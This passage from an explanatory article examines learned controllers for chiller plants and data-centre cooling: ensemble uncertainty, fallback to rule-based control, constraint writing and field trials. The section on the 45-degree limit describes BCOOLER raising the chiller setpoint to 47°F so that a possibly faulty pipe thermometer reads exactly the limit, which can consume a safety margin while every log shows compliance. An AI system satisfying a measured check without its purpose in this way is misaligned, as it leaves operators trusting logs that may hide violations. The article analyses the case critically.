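All of this assumes that disagreement between the networks matches the error in their forecasts, and there is good evidence that it often doesn't. BCOOLER's ensemble follows a method from *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016), by Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell of DeepMind. They recommend that each network forecast both a value and the likely size of its own error. Luo and colleagues instead describe training BCOOLER's networks only to minimise squared error and using the spread of their forecasts to measure uncertainty. When Lakshminarayanan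 and colleagues tested this simpler approach on one large benchmark, a range that should have contained 80 per cent of the outcomes contained only 20 per cent.

A rough calculation shows what that would mean for α. In a Gaussian distribution, 80 per cent of outcomes lie within 1.28 standard deviations of the mean, and 20 per cent lie within 0.25. If 1.28σ covers only 20 per cent of outcomes, the true standard deviation is about five times σ. A margin of one σ is then only a fifth of the true standard deviation, and an action at the boundary would break the limit about 42 per cent of the time. BCOOLER's spread was probably less misleading than this, because the benchmark task was to guess a song's release year from its sound, and water temperature a few minutes ahead is much easier to predict. But Luo and colleagues don't report how often the actual peaks exceeded μ + σ, so people outside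 the project can't tell how much protection the margin gave.

Using ten networks instead of five doesn't solve the problem. On most of the benchmarks that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues report, a single network that predicted its own error estimated uncertainty much better than the spread of ten networks' predictions did.

Part of the reason is that some errors come from events that the inputs don't contain. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, splits the uncertainty of an ensemble into two parts:

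total variance = average of the networks' own variances + variance of their mean forecasts

The first part covers noise, such as a crowd arriving at a restaurant just after BCOOLER has acted. All ten networks may agree on a forecast that misses the crowd. BCOOLER's individual networks don't forecast variances, so its σ contains only the second part.

The second part is also incomplete. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, examined ensembles whose members differ only in their random start and the order of the data, as BCOOLER's did. They fitted ten such networks to artificial data generated from a known curve. In one region, all ten missed the curve in a similar way, so their disagreement stayed low. They also generated 20 fresh datasets and trained ten networks on each to see how much the forecasts would change with different data. A single ensemble captured only part of that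 variation. For safety-critical uses, they advise treating ensemble disagreement as a lower bound on uncertainty and checking for shared errors separately.

Luo and colleagues encountered a shared error of this kind. The plant's old rules had sent much the same commands every day, so networks trained on those records often ignored the command and forecast from the sensor readings alone. If all ten networks do this, they forecast nearly the same peak for every candidate command, the spread between them doesn't expose the error, and the filter can't separate safe commands from dangerous ones. The engineers found the fault by changing one setting at a time and comparing the change in the forecast with what cooling experts expected.

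*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) is more favourable to ensembles. In its experiments, the randomness of training accounted for more of the uncertainty that comes from limited knowledge than the choice of data did, so an ensemble captures most of it. The paper differs from Jiménez and colleagues only on how much the part an ensemble leaves out matters. That part was probably not negligible for BCOOLER, which had about 10,000 examples from each month of operation and older records that covered a narrow range of commands. An ensemble was still a sensible choice. The 2026 survey calls ensembles the de facto gold standard for estimating uncertainty in neural networks, although their lead narrows once engineers have calibrated the individual networks.

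There is a fairly cheap remedy. Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, tested ensembles that predict the results of engineering simulations, and they warn against reading the spread as a calibrated error range. They compare the forecasts with outcomes that the networks have not trained on and calculate a scale factor:

s = √(average of e²/σ²)

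Here e is the actual error. Multiplying every σ by s makes the spread match the typical error on those cases. On a set of car-aerodynamics simulations, this brought the share of outcomes inside the predicted ranges close to the intended level for new cars of the same body type.

BCOOLER could have used the same correction, because it received measurements every few minutes showing how high each reading had gone. With s = 3, candidate A in the example would have scored 6.7 + 0.3 = 7.0 degrees and only just passed, while C would have scored 7.2 and failed. But Tangsali and colleagues note that a scale fitted on familiar cases may not work for unfamiliar ones, and the filter matters most for commands unlike any in the records.

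Even without correction, the spread is useful for comparing candidates. Networks trained on the same records usually disagree more about a command that has rarely been tried on the plant, so the filter keeps such a command further from the limits. Treating α as a setting for how cautious the filter is is safer than treating it as the probability of staying within the limit.

### Handing the plant back

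The filter can fail by letting a bad command through or by rejecting every command. BCOOLER's switching rules cover both failures. The ordinary rule-based controller ran the plant by default, and the building management system ignored BCOOLER's recommendations until an operator flipped a switch to accept them.

One rule automatically ended BCOOLER's control when it had broken a constraint by more than a tolerated amount. Like Google's continuous monitoring, this check relies on sensor readings, so it works even when all ten networks make the same mistake.

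The other automatic exit applied when BCOOLER produced no action. Rawat describes this as handing control back "when no action it can take is safe", which slightly overstates the danger. An empty shortlist means that no candidate passed the tests, and Luo and colleagues name software bugs and conflicting constraints as causes. Contradictory limits can empty the list on a mild day when the plant is in no danger. When the plant is at its limits, for example on a very hot afternoon, the old rules may do no better, because nobody tests their commands against a forecast. The main benefit of handing back control is that the staff know how the old controller behaves.

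Either the DeepMind and Google team or Trane could also end BCOOLER's control by hand, even if their only reason was discomfort with a recommendation. After such a stop, only Trane, which managed the building's controls, could let BCOOLER resume.

Luo and colleagues don't say why a person must restart the controller, but there are good reasons to require it. If someone stops the controller because a command looks wrong, the objection isn't in the software, so the software can't detect when it has been resolved. Stops also help people find faults. Luo and colleagues discovered some faults in the sensor data only by watching BCOOLER closely or noticing that the plant had stopped using it, and those faults might have stayed hidden if the controller had restarted by itself. While waiting for a person, the plant runs on its old rules and loses only some energy savings. Luo and colleagues state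 the restart rule only for manual stops and leave it unclear whether an operator also had to act after an automatic one.

### The two trials

Each trial lasted three months. BCOOLER and Trane's rule-based controller alternated daily, so both ran in similar weather and on a similar mix of weekdays and weekends. Luo and colleagues excluded data from the first two hours after each switch, when the plant was still responding to the previous controller's commands.

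They then grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and how much cooling the buildings needed, and compared BCOOLER with the old controller only within each group. The final figure is the average difference across these groups, weighted by the time the plant spent in each.

BCOOLER used about 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent less at the other, and kept to the observation limits about as well as the old rules did. Those rules were somewhat harder to beat than usual because the engineers had improved them while preparing the sites. Luo and colleagues think savings would be larger against an average plant.

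Khabbazi and colleagues consider 71 per cent of the papers they reviewed likely to give unreliable estimates of savings, mainly because the researchers compared a real building with a simulated baseline, controlled only a small part of the building, or tested for less than a week. In the tests that avoided these problems, the average energy saving in commercial buildings, weighted towards longer tests, was 15 per cent. BCOOLER's results are easy to believe because its trials used a measured baseline and lasted long enough, and the savings were a little below that average.

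BCOOLER's reward counted only the energy used by the chiller plant. If BCOOLER sent out warmer water and fans elsewhere in the building used more electricity to deliver the same cooling, the reward would not have included that increase.

Daily switching may also have helped BCOOLER. Khabbazi and colleagues note that a building's walls and floors store heat, and that the effects of a change in control can take days to disappear. If one controller lets the building warm up slightly, the next has to cool it down, and two hours may not be enough to remove this effect. The effect was probably small here, because BCOOLER controlled the water plant and did not change the room temperatures people had chosen. Luo and colleagues also give no range of uncertainty for the two percentages, and 91 per cent of the papers in the review likewise omit uncertainty ranges for their results.

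The season matters more, because both trials took place between warm and cool weather, and BCOOLER saved most when the weather was cool and the load was light. In hot weather with a heavy load, the machines run close to full capacity and there is less to optimise, so savings over a whole year in a hot climate could well be lower than 9 per cent. Rawat treats the results as coming from two live field experiments, not as evidence of a broad and lasting rollout, which seems right.

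BCOOLER's filter tested forecasts of a thermometer's reading, which could differ from the water's true temperature. At times, a thermometer inside a chiller read two degrees Fahrenheit higher than the one on the main supply pipe, although both measured nearly the same water. The limit of 45 degrees applied to the pipe's reading. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47, which brought the pipe's reading to exactly 45 and saved energy. If the pipe's thermometer was accurate, this correctly compensated for the error in the chiller's thermometer. If the pipe's thermometer was reading low, the water was warmer than the facility manager had intended, and every forecast would still have passed the test.

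The trials don show how much the filter contributed on its own. Luo and colleagues did not test versions of BCOOLER with parts removed, because each version would have needed weeks of testing in comparable weather. They also didn't publish how many candidates the filter rejected because of disagreement alone, which would have easily shown whether adding σ to the forecast changed any decisions.

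## What happened when engineers wrote the constraints down?

BCOOLER could enforce only the limits that somebody had written into its configuration. The rule-based controllers had never needed such a list, because their programmers had chosen commands that kept the plant safe. A program that searches 100,000 candidates for the one that uses the least energy will evaluate commands that no programmer would have chosen, so it needs explicit limits.

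Before the trials, Luo and colleagues worked with Trane and the facility managers to list 59 constraints on BCOOLER's actions and 24 on its observations, though the controller had only 12 settings. Compiling the list was slow and error-prone, and the engineers kept correcting it after BCOOLER had started running the plants.

### Recognising a violation and listing them all

Facility managers can easily tell whether something is wrong when they look at a plant. Nobody had ever asked them to list, in advance and in mathematical form, everything that could be wrong, and they found it very hard.

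Someone judging a single situation can consider the weather, the load and the quirks of a particular pump. A list of constraints has to cover situations that have not come up yet, and under the old rules most combinations of settings never came up. For example, a manager who has never seen the plant run with very cold condenser water and a low flow has probably never had to decide whether that is acceptable.

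The format also restricted what a manager could ask for. Each constraint was an inequality containing commands, sensor readings or both. To keep the forecasting simple, the engineers also required each observation constraint to limit one particular sensor reading that BCOOLER's commands could affect. A manager worried about a rough-sounding chiller could not express that concern as a constraint unless a sensor tracked the problem.

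Even a correct limit could fail if its units didn't match the sensor's, and Luo and colleagues found such mismatches in the plant's data. If a limit of 45 were meant in Fahrenheit but the thermometer reported Celsius, for example, the constraint would allow water up to 45°C (113°F) instead of 45°F (7.2°C). The team turned the faults it found at the first site into a checklist, which made the work at the second site much quicker.

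### One limit, taken apart

Luo and colleagues publish one of the more complicated observation constraints:

t₁ ≤ min(h₃, 3 + max(h₁, min(l₁, l₁ + (h₁ − l₁)/(h₂ − l₂) × (o₁ − l₂))))

They explain only that t₁ is a measured temperature and that the other symbols are a mix of measurements and values the facility manager chooses, which may change over time. Based on the algebra, the limit appears to vary with conditions.

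The innermost part is a straight line that equals l₁ when the measurement o₁ is at l₂, and h₁ when o₁ is at h₂. The min and max around it keep its value between l₁ and h₁. The formula then adds 3 degrees of tolerance, and the outermost min caps the result at h₃.

A limit like this would let a plant supply warmer water in mild weather, when the building needs less cooling. Suppose that o₁ is the outdoor temperature and that the manager wants water at 50°F when it is 60 or cooler outside, sliding down to 44 when it is 80 or hotter, with an absolute cap of 52. (These numbers are invented.)

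| Outdoor temperature | Sliding value | Plus 3 | Limit after the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55°F | 50°F | 53°F | 52°F |
| 70°F | 47°F | 50°F | 50°F |
| 85°F | 44°F | 47°F | 47°F |

The formula works this way only if h₁ is lower than l₁. If someone swaps the two values, the sliding value is 50 in all weather and the limit stays at 52. On the hottest day the controller may then supply water five degrees warmer than the manager intended, without any error message. The manager would probably object at once to 52-degree water on a hot afternoon, but could easily miss the mistake in the formula.

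### Limits that conflicted and limits that were too tight

Some action constraints contained values that the facility managers had chosen, and the constraints interacted. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one constraint requires at least as many condenser pumps as chillers, another requires at least 1,400 gallons a minute for each running pump, and the manager has capped the total flow at 4,000 gallons a minute. These constraints are compatible with two chillers. If the weather makes a third chiller necessary, the three pumps need at least 4,200 gallons a minute, which exceeds the cap.

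The engineers discovered conflicts like this by tracing why BCOOLER's shortlist was sometimes empty. They identified the conflicting constraints and worked with Trane to fix them. Such a conflict is easy to notice when it occurs because the plant goes back to its old controller, but one that arises only on hot days may take months to appear.

If a limit is too tight but still permits some commands, the system keeps running and the main symptom is a higher electricity bill. The engineers found such limits by regularly comparing BCOOLER's decisions with the old controller's. Several times, the old controller had taken an action that BCOOLER would also have chosen if the constraints had allowed it. Luo and colleagues worked with Trane again to relax those constraints.

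The old controller is a sensible benchmark because the plant had already run that way. But it took certain actions only in particular circumstances, and a relaxed limit may permit them in others. Suppose the old rules used warmer water only on dry days. Humidity might have been the reason, since cold coils also remove moisture from the air. A higher limit that applied in all weather would allow warmer water on humid days too.

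Both ways of finding mistakes reveal limits that are too strict. A missing limit never empties the shortlist, and it would show up in the comparison only if someone also looked for commands that BCOOLER sent and the old controller never would. A person would have to judge each of those commands, because some of them produced the savings. The engineers also had a stronger incentive to look for overly strict limits, which reduced the savings they wanted to demonstrate. For missing limits, the project seems to have relied mostly on people who watched the plant and could switch BCOOLER off.

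### How often the controllers broke the limits

In one of the trials, BCOOLER met the observation constraints most of the time, about as often as the old controller did. A reading a tenth of a degree over the limit lowers this rate as much as one five degrees over, so the rate is a poor measure of how serious the violations were.

Some violations came from faults in the list of constraints. At times the limits were so tight that both controllers broke them, which Luo and colleagues take as further evidence that suitable constraints are hard to write. If the old controller had regularly broken a limit without complaints from the occupants, the building probably didn't need that limit.

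Violation counts from different projects are therefore hard to compare. Zhan and colleagues report 2,000 hours of experiments in a working data centre without any violation of safety or operating constraints. That could reflect a better controller, easier limits or both. *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025), a case study from an Australian university, compares a learned controller with a rule-based one on the same limits. The learned controller more often broke the lower limit on part load ratio, the share of its capacity a running chiller uses, but only briefly and when the campus needed very little cooling. The paper still describes it as having "superior constraint adherence", apparently because it did better on other measures, such as matching the load.

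A controller can also do its job badly while staying within its hard limits. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned controller on the heating network of a research factory in Darmstadt. In production mode the network is supposed to supply heat at 70°C, but the fallback controller takes over only if the middle of the buffer tank leaves the range from 45 to 85°C. Over three days of real operation, the learned controller fell short of the target temperature by 3.5°C, compared with 1.1°C for the rule-based controller, although it had done slightly better than the rules in simulation. A tank can be several degrees too cool and still be well within the limits, so the fallback does not protect against this kind of failure.

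### Other ways to get at what operators want

In Darmstadt, the reward included a penalty for missing the target temperature, so someone had to decide how bad a cold tank was compared with a high gas bill. Lademann and colleagues note that operators can't put a price on security of supply or on wear. The project therefore used the rule-based controller as a reference for choosing weights it could justify. This avoids asking people for numbers they don't have, but it assumes that the old controller balanced those aims about right.

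Inverse constraint learning, a more formal version of the same idea, tries to recover unstated constraints from an expert's behaviour. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes the procedure, which starts from a known reward and recordings of the expert. The algorithm finds a policy that earns as much reward as possible under the current guess at the constraint. It then revises the guess to separate, as sharply as possible, the states this policy visits from those the expert visits. If the policy earns more reward by going somewhere the expert never goes, the algorithm infers that the place is off limits.

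A chiller plant's old controller is the obvious expert because its logs already exist, but the method assumes that the expert pursues the reward as far as the constraints allow. A rule-based controller avoids many efficient settings only because nobody programmed it to use them. The algorithm would probably treat those settings as forbidden, producing over-tight constraints like those that Luo and colleagues had to remove.

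Some of the missing knowledge is already written down. In *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*, Neubauer, Hong and colleagues (2026) describe buildings whose information is scattered across manuals, incomplete records and cryptic sensor names that differ between manufacturers. They reviewed 66 studies of language models in building operations, published up to March 2026, and judged none ready for industry adoption, but they recommend supervised trials for some modest jobs, such as tidying up sensor names and answering operators' questions from the manuals. Such tools could plausibly draft part of a constraint list and catch mismatched units, though managers would still have to supply any knowledge they had not written down.

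### Forecasts that ignored the command

Even a well-written observation constraint is useless if the forecast behind it is wrong about what a command will do. For example, the forecasts from BCOOLER's early networks often didn't depend on the command, because the old rules had hardly varied it.

Suppose the old controller always set the chillers to 44°F. A network trained on that controller's logs may still predict 44-degree water when the setpoint is 50, so the filter will allow the command even though the limit is 45. Testing the network on more of the same logs won't reveal the fault, because the setpoint hardly varies there either.

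Luo and colleagues used what they call unit tests to catch the problem. The term comes from software engineering, where it means small checks that one part of a program behaves as expected. Each test takes a recorded state of the plant, changes only one setting, and compares the resulting change in the forecast with what engineers expect. In one test, the chillers start at 42 degrees, and the engineers check how the forecast energy use changes when the setpoint moves half a degree up or down.

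The expected answers came from cooling experts and from the plant's records. The experts said, for example, that running too many chillers at a low load wastes energy, and the engineers confirmed this by comparing only hours with similar outdoor conditions. At a load of around 200 tons (about 700 kilowatts of cooling), two chillers used more energy than one, while at 800 tons two used less. When a test changed two chillers to one, the output of early versions of the network did not change.

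The team collected a few dozen such relationships and generated many tests from them. It combined the results into one score, the average gap between the forecast change and the expected change, scaled to make different quantities comparable. This score became the main criterion for deploying a new model.

To fix the networks, the team cut the sensor inputs from 176 to 50 and selected separate inputs for each group of forecasts. The water flow forecast, for instance, might need only the flow setpoint and a few readings from around the pump. These changes sometimes increased the ordinary prediction error, but the team accepted this because they made the forecasts respond to commands.

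Even then the networks failed to learn how the number of condenser pumps affected energy use. The engineers suspected that the old controller's rules had produced such strong correlations in its data that the networks couldn't isolate the pumps' effect. They eventually dropped the old records and trained only on data from BCOOLER's own operation, although the old records were about ten times as large.

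Like the constraint list, the tests cover only what somebody thought to include. But they are easier to write, because an expert only has to say what should happen when one setting changes.

### A 45-degree limit and a 47-degree command

BCOOLER shows how a controller can satisfy a correctly written limit without necessarily doing what the limit was for. The limit was 45°F, measured by the thermometer on the main supply pipe. Each chiller's internal loop used the chiller's own thermometer to reach its setpoint. That thermometer read 2 degrees higher, so a setpoint of 45°F gave a reading of 43°F on the pipe. BCOOLER raised the setpoint to 47°F, which brought the pipe reading to 45°F.

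Luo and colleagues list this among the improvements BCOOLER discovered, and describe it as learning to "internally recalibrate" the sensors. They are right if the chiller's thermometer was faulty, because a setpoint of 45 would then have made the water two degrees colder than necessary.

The readings alone can't establish which thermometer was wrong, however. The true temperature of the water depends on the answer:

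| Source of the disagreement | True temperature at a setpoint of 45°F | True temperature at a setpoint of 47°F |
|---|---|---|
| The chiller's thermometer reads 2 degrees high | 43°F | 45°F |
| The chiller's reads 1 high and the pipe's reads 1 low | 44°F | 46°F |
| The pipe's thermometer reads 2 degrees low | 45°F | 47°F |

In all three cases the pipe's reading is 43 at the lower setpoint and 45 at the higher one, so BCOOLER receives the same data, makes the same choice and earns the same reward. If the pipe's thermometer is the faulty one, the water is two degrees over the limit whenever the controller lets the reading reach the limit, but every log still shows that the limit was met.

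At a setpoint of 45, the water stays within the limit in every row. The disagreement between the thermometers was an accidental safety margin, and BCOOLER used it up. Neither the filter nor the automatic check for violations would have detected this, because both relied on the pipe's reading. An action constraint capping the chiller's setpoint at 45 would have kept the margin, since that setpoint relies on a different thermometer, but the permitted range at one of the sites went up to 52.

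Some evidence supports the harmless explanation. When only one chiller is running, its thermometer and the pipe's should nearly agree, and Luo and colleagues show an example where they didn't until somebody recalibrated the chillers' thermometers. That suggests the staff thought those instruments were at fault, at least on that occasion. But once recalibration makes the chiller's thermometer accurate, a setpoint of 47 really does produce 47-degree water, and the learned correction causes a violation. BCOOLER retrained every day, but each day added only about 300 examples to months of older ones, so it might have taken a while to adjust.

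An error of 2°F, or about 1.1°C, is ordinary. *A labeled dataset for building HVAC systems*, which researchers use to test fault detection, includes errors of 1 and 2°C in a chiller's outgoing-water thermometer among its standard faults. In the residential trial reported in *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025), a learned controller used the temperature of the returning air, while the thermostat that carried out its commands used its own, coarser sensor. Because of this mismatch, the thermostat often stopped the equipment early, and the controller then learned from misleading data about the effects of its commands.

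A faulty sensor inside a feedback loop is hard to spot because the controller brings its reading back to the setpoint. If a thermometer reads two degrees high, the controller overcools by two degrees and the reading looks normal. Chahine and Noura (2026), in *BRICK-Automated Virtual Temperature Sensors for Sensor Fault Detection, Isolation, and Discrimination*, therefore predict each temperature from the other sensors and raise an alarm when the prediction and the reading differ too much. On simulated data from an air handler, their method flagged 83 per cent of the days on which the supply-air thermometer read 2°C high, with no false alarms, and it did better on the other errors they tried. For the 2°C errors, though, it ranked a healthy neighbouring thermometer as the most likely to be faulty and the faulty one second. BCOOLER's engineers would have had the same difficulty identifying the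 faulty sensor from a disagreement about half that size.

Physics can provide an outside reference. The heat that a chiller passes to its condenser water should roughly equal the heat it takes from the chilled water plus the energy its compressor uses. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Gradient-Descent-Integrated Physics-Informed Autoencoder*, built a check of this kind into a neural network and tested it on records from a data centre in Guangzhou, with artificial faults added. The network caught, on average, about 20 per cent more of the faults than networks without their changes. Such a check needs enough other working sensors. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) points out that a simple thermostat needs only one sensor per zone.

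Sensor errors don't always matter this much. Saad Saoud (2026), in *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing*, simulated a building that increases its ventilation when carbon dioxide passes a threshold. With eight times the normal sensor drift, the controller chose differently from one with perfect information on 7 per cent of steps, yet air quality, comfort and energy use hardly changed. Errors could do little harm in that building because the extra ventilation achieved little even with perfect information, leaving the air above the threshold 41 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent without it. The simulated drift also went up and down at random, and the controller didn't try to run close to the limit. However, BCOOLER ran close to its limit, so a constant error in the pipe's thermometer would have warmed the water by the full two degrees.

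## How can a cooling controller learn without endangering the servers?

A controller can't learn what a fan or valve does from data in which that device's setting hardly changes, as BCOOLER's early networks showed. But some changes are dangerous on a plant that cools working servers. Lazic and colleagues experimented on the live plant, Zhan and colleagues relied on logs, and Meta used a simulator.

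### Random commands on a live server floor

The Google floor had dozens of air handlers, each with a fan and a water valve. Each unit had its own conventional controller, so some units could end up at full power while others did little. Lazic and colleagues wanted one controller to set all the fans and valves, so they needed a model of how each one affects the temperatures and air pressures around it.

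They got the data by changing every fan and valve at random. Their starting model predicted that nothing would ever change, so it couldn't help to judge whether a command was safe. The safety came from the rule that generated the commands:

u[t+1] = max(u_min, min(u_max, u[t] + v))

Here u[t] is the present setting, u_min and u_max are the ends of the allowed range, and v is a random number drawn uniformly between −Δ and Δ. Every 30 seconds the rule adds v to the setting. If the result falls outside the range, the rule uses the nearest end instead. Each change is capped at Δ because large jumps may wear out the hardware over time.

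Suppose a fan may run between 40 and 80 per cent of full speed, may change by at most 5 points per step, and starts at 76. (The numbers are invented.)

| Step | Random change | Sum | Fan speed sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | 79 | 79 |
| 2 | +4 | 83 | 80 |
| 3 | −2 | 78 | 78 |
| 4 | −5 | 73 | 73 |
| 5 | +1 | 74 | 74 |

This fan needs at least eight steps, or four minutes, to fall from 80 to 40, but over a few hours small steps can take it across its whole range. If the range had no limits, the fan's typical distance from its starting point after n steps would be Δ√(n/3), which is about 55 points over the 360 steps in three hours. Because every fan and valve moves independently, the model can separate their effects.

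Lazic and colleagues used historical logs to choose safe ranges for the settings, although the logs were less useful for training. For a floor without logs, they suggest starting with a narrow range and widening it gradually.

The rule limits the commands but does not guarantee safe temperatures. The old controllers may have used every fan speed in the range without ever running several neighbouring fans at the lowest speed while the servers were busy. Dozens of independent random walks are very unlikely to reach their minimum together across the whole floor, but a few could do so in one corner. A reviewer of Lazic and colleagues' paper asked whether the team was also monitoring temperatures at critical points during exploration, but the published version describes only the limits on the commands.

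### The same limits inside the optimiser

After the exploration, a program used the model to choose commands. It minimised a predicted cost, added up over a short period ahead:

Σ q(x − x_target)² + Σ r(u − u_min)²

The first sum penalises deviations of temperatures and pressures (x) from their targets, and the second penalises fan speed and water use. The weights q and r set how much each matters.

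An optimiser that searches freely may return a command outside the limits. Lazic and colleagues prevented this by writing every command as

u[t] = max(u_min, min(u_max, u[t−1] + Δ tanh(z)))

The optimiser may pick any number for z. The function tanh turns it into a number between −1 and 1, so the setting can't change by more than Δ, and the max and min keep it in range as before. If the fan in the example is at 76, even z = 1,000 raises the sum only to 81, which the min then reduces to 80. If the model is badly wrong, the optimiser can still choose a bad command, but not one that breaks these limits.

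The controller limits temperature less strictly, because temperature appears in the objective only as a target. The optimiser can let an aisle get warmer if cooling it would take too much fan power, and no constraint forbids a temperature above the maximum. Two things protect the servers: a low enough target, and a new plan every 30 seconds that corrects small errors before they grow.

Lazic and colleagues also grouped neighbouring sensors and regulated the median of each group, using these medians in the cost function instead of individual readings, partly so that a failed sensor would not mislead the controller. Suppose four sensors read 22°C and a fifth, which is broken, reads 60°C. Their mean is almost 30°C, which would make the controller overcool the aisle, but the median is still 22°C. Now suppose the fifth sensor works and reads 31°C because a panel has come loose and hot air is leaking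 in. The median is again 22°C, so the controller does nothing about the hot spot. A separate alarm on the highest reading in each group would cover this gap with little drawback, since a broken sensor would then cause a false alarm without disturbing the control.

### Three hours of exploration against a week of logs

Lazic and colleagues trained a version of the model on each of three data sets and let each version control the floor's cooling for about a day. The first set came from three hours of random commands within a safe range. The second was a week of the old controllers' logs, 56 times as much data as the first. The third came from three hours in which the controller always sent the command that looked best so far, again within a safe range but without deliberate variation. The costs below combine fan power and water use in arbitrary units, and cover only the data where temperature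 and pressure were close to their targets.

| Training data | Share of data close to target | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Three hours of random commands | 86% | 110 |
| A week of ordinary logs | 77% | 118 |
| Three hours of the controller's best guesses | 88% | 140 |

Random exploration gave the cheapest control at every combination of server load and water temperature compared, but its lead over the version trained on the logs was modest. Averaged over all the data, whether or not the floor was on target, the two versions cost almost the same (115.9 and 116.6). The main benefit of exploration was therefore that the floor stayed closer to its targets for the same money. The test was also short, with only one day for each version.

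The logs were less informative because the old controllers had kept the air leaving each unit a fixed number of degrees above the water entering it. A model can predict such data well by learning that fixed gap, without learning what the valve does. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* notes that researchers rarely connect prediction accuracy with energy savings, and here a model can easily predict well but save little energy. The controller that always followed its best guess had a different problem, because it seldom tried cheaper settings it didn't know about. BCOOLER's exploring steps served the same purpose as the three hours of exploration here.

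The new controller cost 94 per cent as much to run as the old local controllers when both had the same targets, and 90.7 per cent as much when it regulated the cold aisles directly. So coordinating the air handlers saved roughly six percentage points, and controlling the cold-aisle temperature and running slightly closer to its limit saved about three more. Lazic and colleagues call the 9 per cent only a potential saving, because they compared about a day of their controller with a week of the old ones. By their cost measure, the old controllers were about 10 per cent cheaper when the load was light and the water cool.

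### Learning from logs alone

Most data-centre owners would not let a program move their fans at random. Zhan and colleagues worked at a centre in China that hosts the servers of a large video-sharing site. Its operator at first let them control only four of the 11 air-cooling units in a room. They trained on 20 months of logs from one room and 15 months from another, around 320,000 records in total at five-minute intervals. The logs covered a narrow range of commands because the old controllers moved the units as a group and staff seldom changed the temperature setpoints.

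To keep the policy away from rarely tried commands, whose value such training tends to overestimate, Zhan and colleagues trained it to maximise, in simplified form,

λ × estimated value − (distance from the logged command)² − inconsistency

The middle term keeps the policy close to what the old controllers did in the same situation. The last term uses a learned model of the room that predicts both forwards and backwards in time. If the model predicts five minutes ahead and then five minutes back, it should return to the starting state. It may fail to do so for commands unlike those in the logs, and the policy's score is then reduced. This check runs only during training, unlike BCOOLER's filter.

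The temperature limit is also used only in training. For each cold-aisle sensor, the reward falls by an amount proportional to ln(1 + e^(T − 25)), where T is the reading and 25°C is the limit. If T is in degrees Celsius, the logarithm is 0.05 at 22°C, 0.69 at 25°C and 3.05 at 28°C. The policy starts to lose reward before it reaches the limit, but the penalty at 25.1°C is barely higher than at 24.9°C. Because each sensor has its own penalty, a single hot spot lowers the reward, whereas it would not count under Google's median.

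The live policy wrote fan speeds and valve openings directly to the units, and Zhan and colleagues describe no runtime filter in between, but they inspected candidate policies before letting any control the plant. They also sent each unit the average of the policy's last five outputs. This prevents sudden jumps, but a change in the policy's output takes 20 minutes to reach the unit in full.

The staged rollout was probably the most important safeguard. After the trial with four units, the operator let the learned controller run six and eventually all of them. In the early stages, the old controllers still ran the remaining units and would have responded if the air had warmed, so a bad policy could have done only limited damage before people knew whether it worked.

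Over 2,000 hours of experiments in 2024, the air-cooling units used 14 to 21 per cent less energy, relative to the servers' energy use, than under the old controllers. These percentages exclude the chillers. In one room the units drew about 25 kilowatts for 550 kilowatts of servers, so the saving was at most about 5 kilowatts. The policy also tended to open the water valves a little more, which can shift load to the chillers, but Zhan and colleagues saw no noticeable change in the chilled-water pumps or the water temperature when they switched it on.

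The largest savings come from comparing the policy's autumn runs with the old controllers' runs in May. In a better-matched test, the policy ran on four units for 14 days, and the old controllers ran for the next 14. The policy used less energy at every level of server load, and both kept the cold aisles below 25°C. The live experiments had no violations, which is good evidence that the policy behaved sensibly in ordinary conditions. But aisle temperatures stayed well below the limit, so the experiments provide little evidence about how the policy would behave near it, where the penalty would have to prevent violations.

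Zhan and colleagues ran a harder test on a small rig with 22 servers and one cooling unit, lowering the temperature limit to 22°C. Temperatures never exceeded the limit under their policy in six-hour runs, but they did under two other learned controllers, both trained on logs from the rig. Training on logs is therefore not safe by itself, and safety depends heavily on how strongly the method discourages unfamiliar commands. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that penalties in the reward may not ensure safety under special conditions, and they leave dedicated handling of the constraints to future work.

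A more cautious way to use logs is to recommend changes and let people decide whether to make them. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) uses records from the Frontier supercomputer to estimate how much small changes in coolant temperature and flow would have saved. The method checks that each change keeps the plant within the range of its training data, and it lists recommendations for reviewers at ten-minute steps. Such a method is unlikely to suggest anything dangerous, but it can't find savings that depend on settings far from those the operators already use.

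### Learning in a simulator

A simulator can supply situations that the logs lack. Meta (2022) described a physics-based model of its data centres that its engineers were at the time coupling with machine learning. The model takes the weather, the servers' power use and the setpoints, and solves differential equations for the resulting temperatures, air pressures and energy use. To train the airflow controller, the software starts from a recorded state of the real building, tries various airflow setpoints in the simulator, and keeps those with the best predicted reward. The controller then learns to reproduce these choices.

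According to Meta, training the controller in a simulator prepares it for rare events missing from the records. It also lets Meta install the controller in a new building that has no records yet. However, Zhan and colleagues rejected simulators partly because simulated plants differ from real ones, and Meta has not published how closely its simulator matches its buildings.

Meta limited the damage a bad policy could do by letting the learned controller set only the supply airflow. Conventional control loops keep the incoming air within its temperature and humidity range, so the controller cannot make the building supply hot air. Too little airflow could still let hot air leak back into the cold aisles.

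In the pilot, the supply fans used 20 per cent less energy on average and the site used 4 per cent less water. The energy saving probably required only a small cut in airflow, because a fan's power rises with the cube of its speed, so about 7 per cent less air is enough to save 20 per cent. Meta says temperatures never went out of specification.

It is less clear how Meta calculated the savings. Its graph shows the learned setpoint and the old controller's setpoint for the same week, so the old controller's setpoint was presumably calculated but not applied. This keeps the weather and the load identical. But the old controller normally responds to the cold-aisle temperature, among other things. If the learned controller supplied less air and the aisles became warmer, the old controller's calculated airflow would be higher than if it had been running the cooling all along, and the saving would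 look too large.

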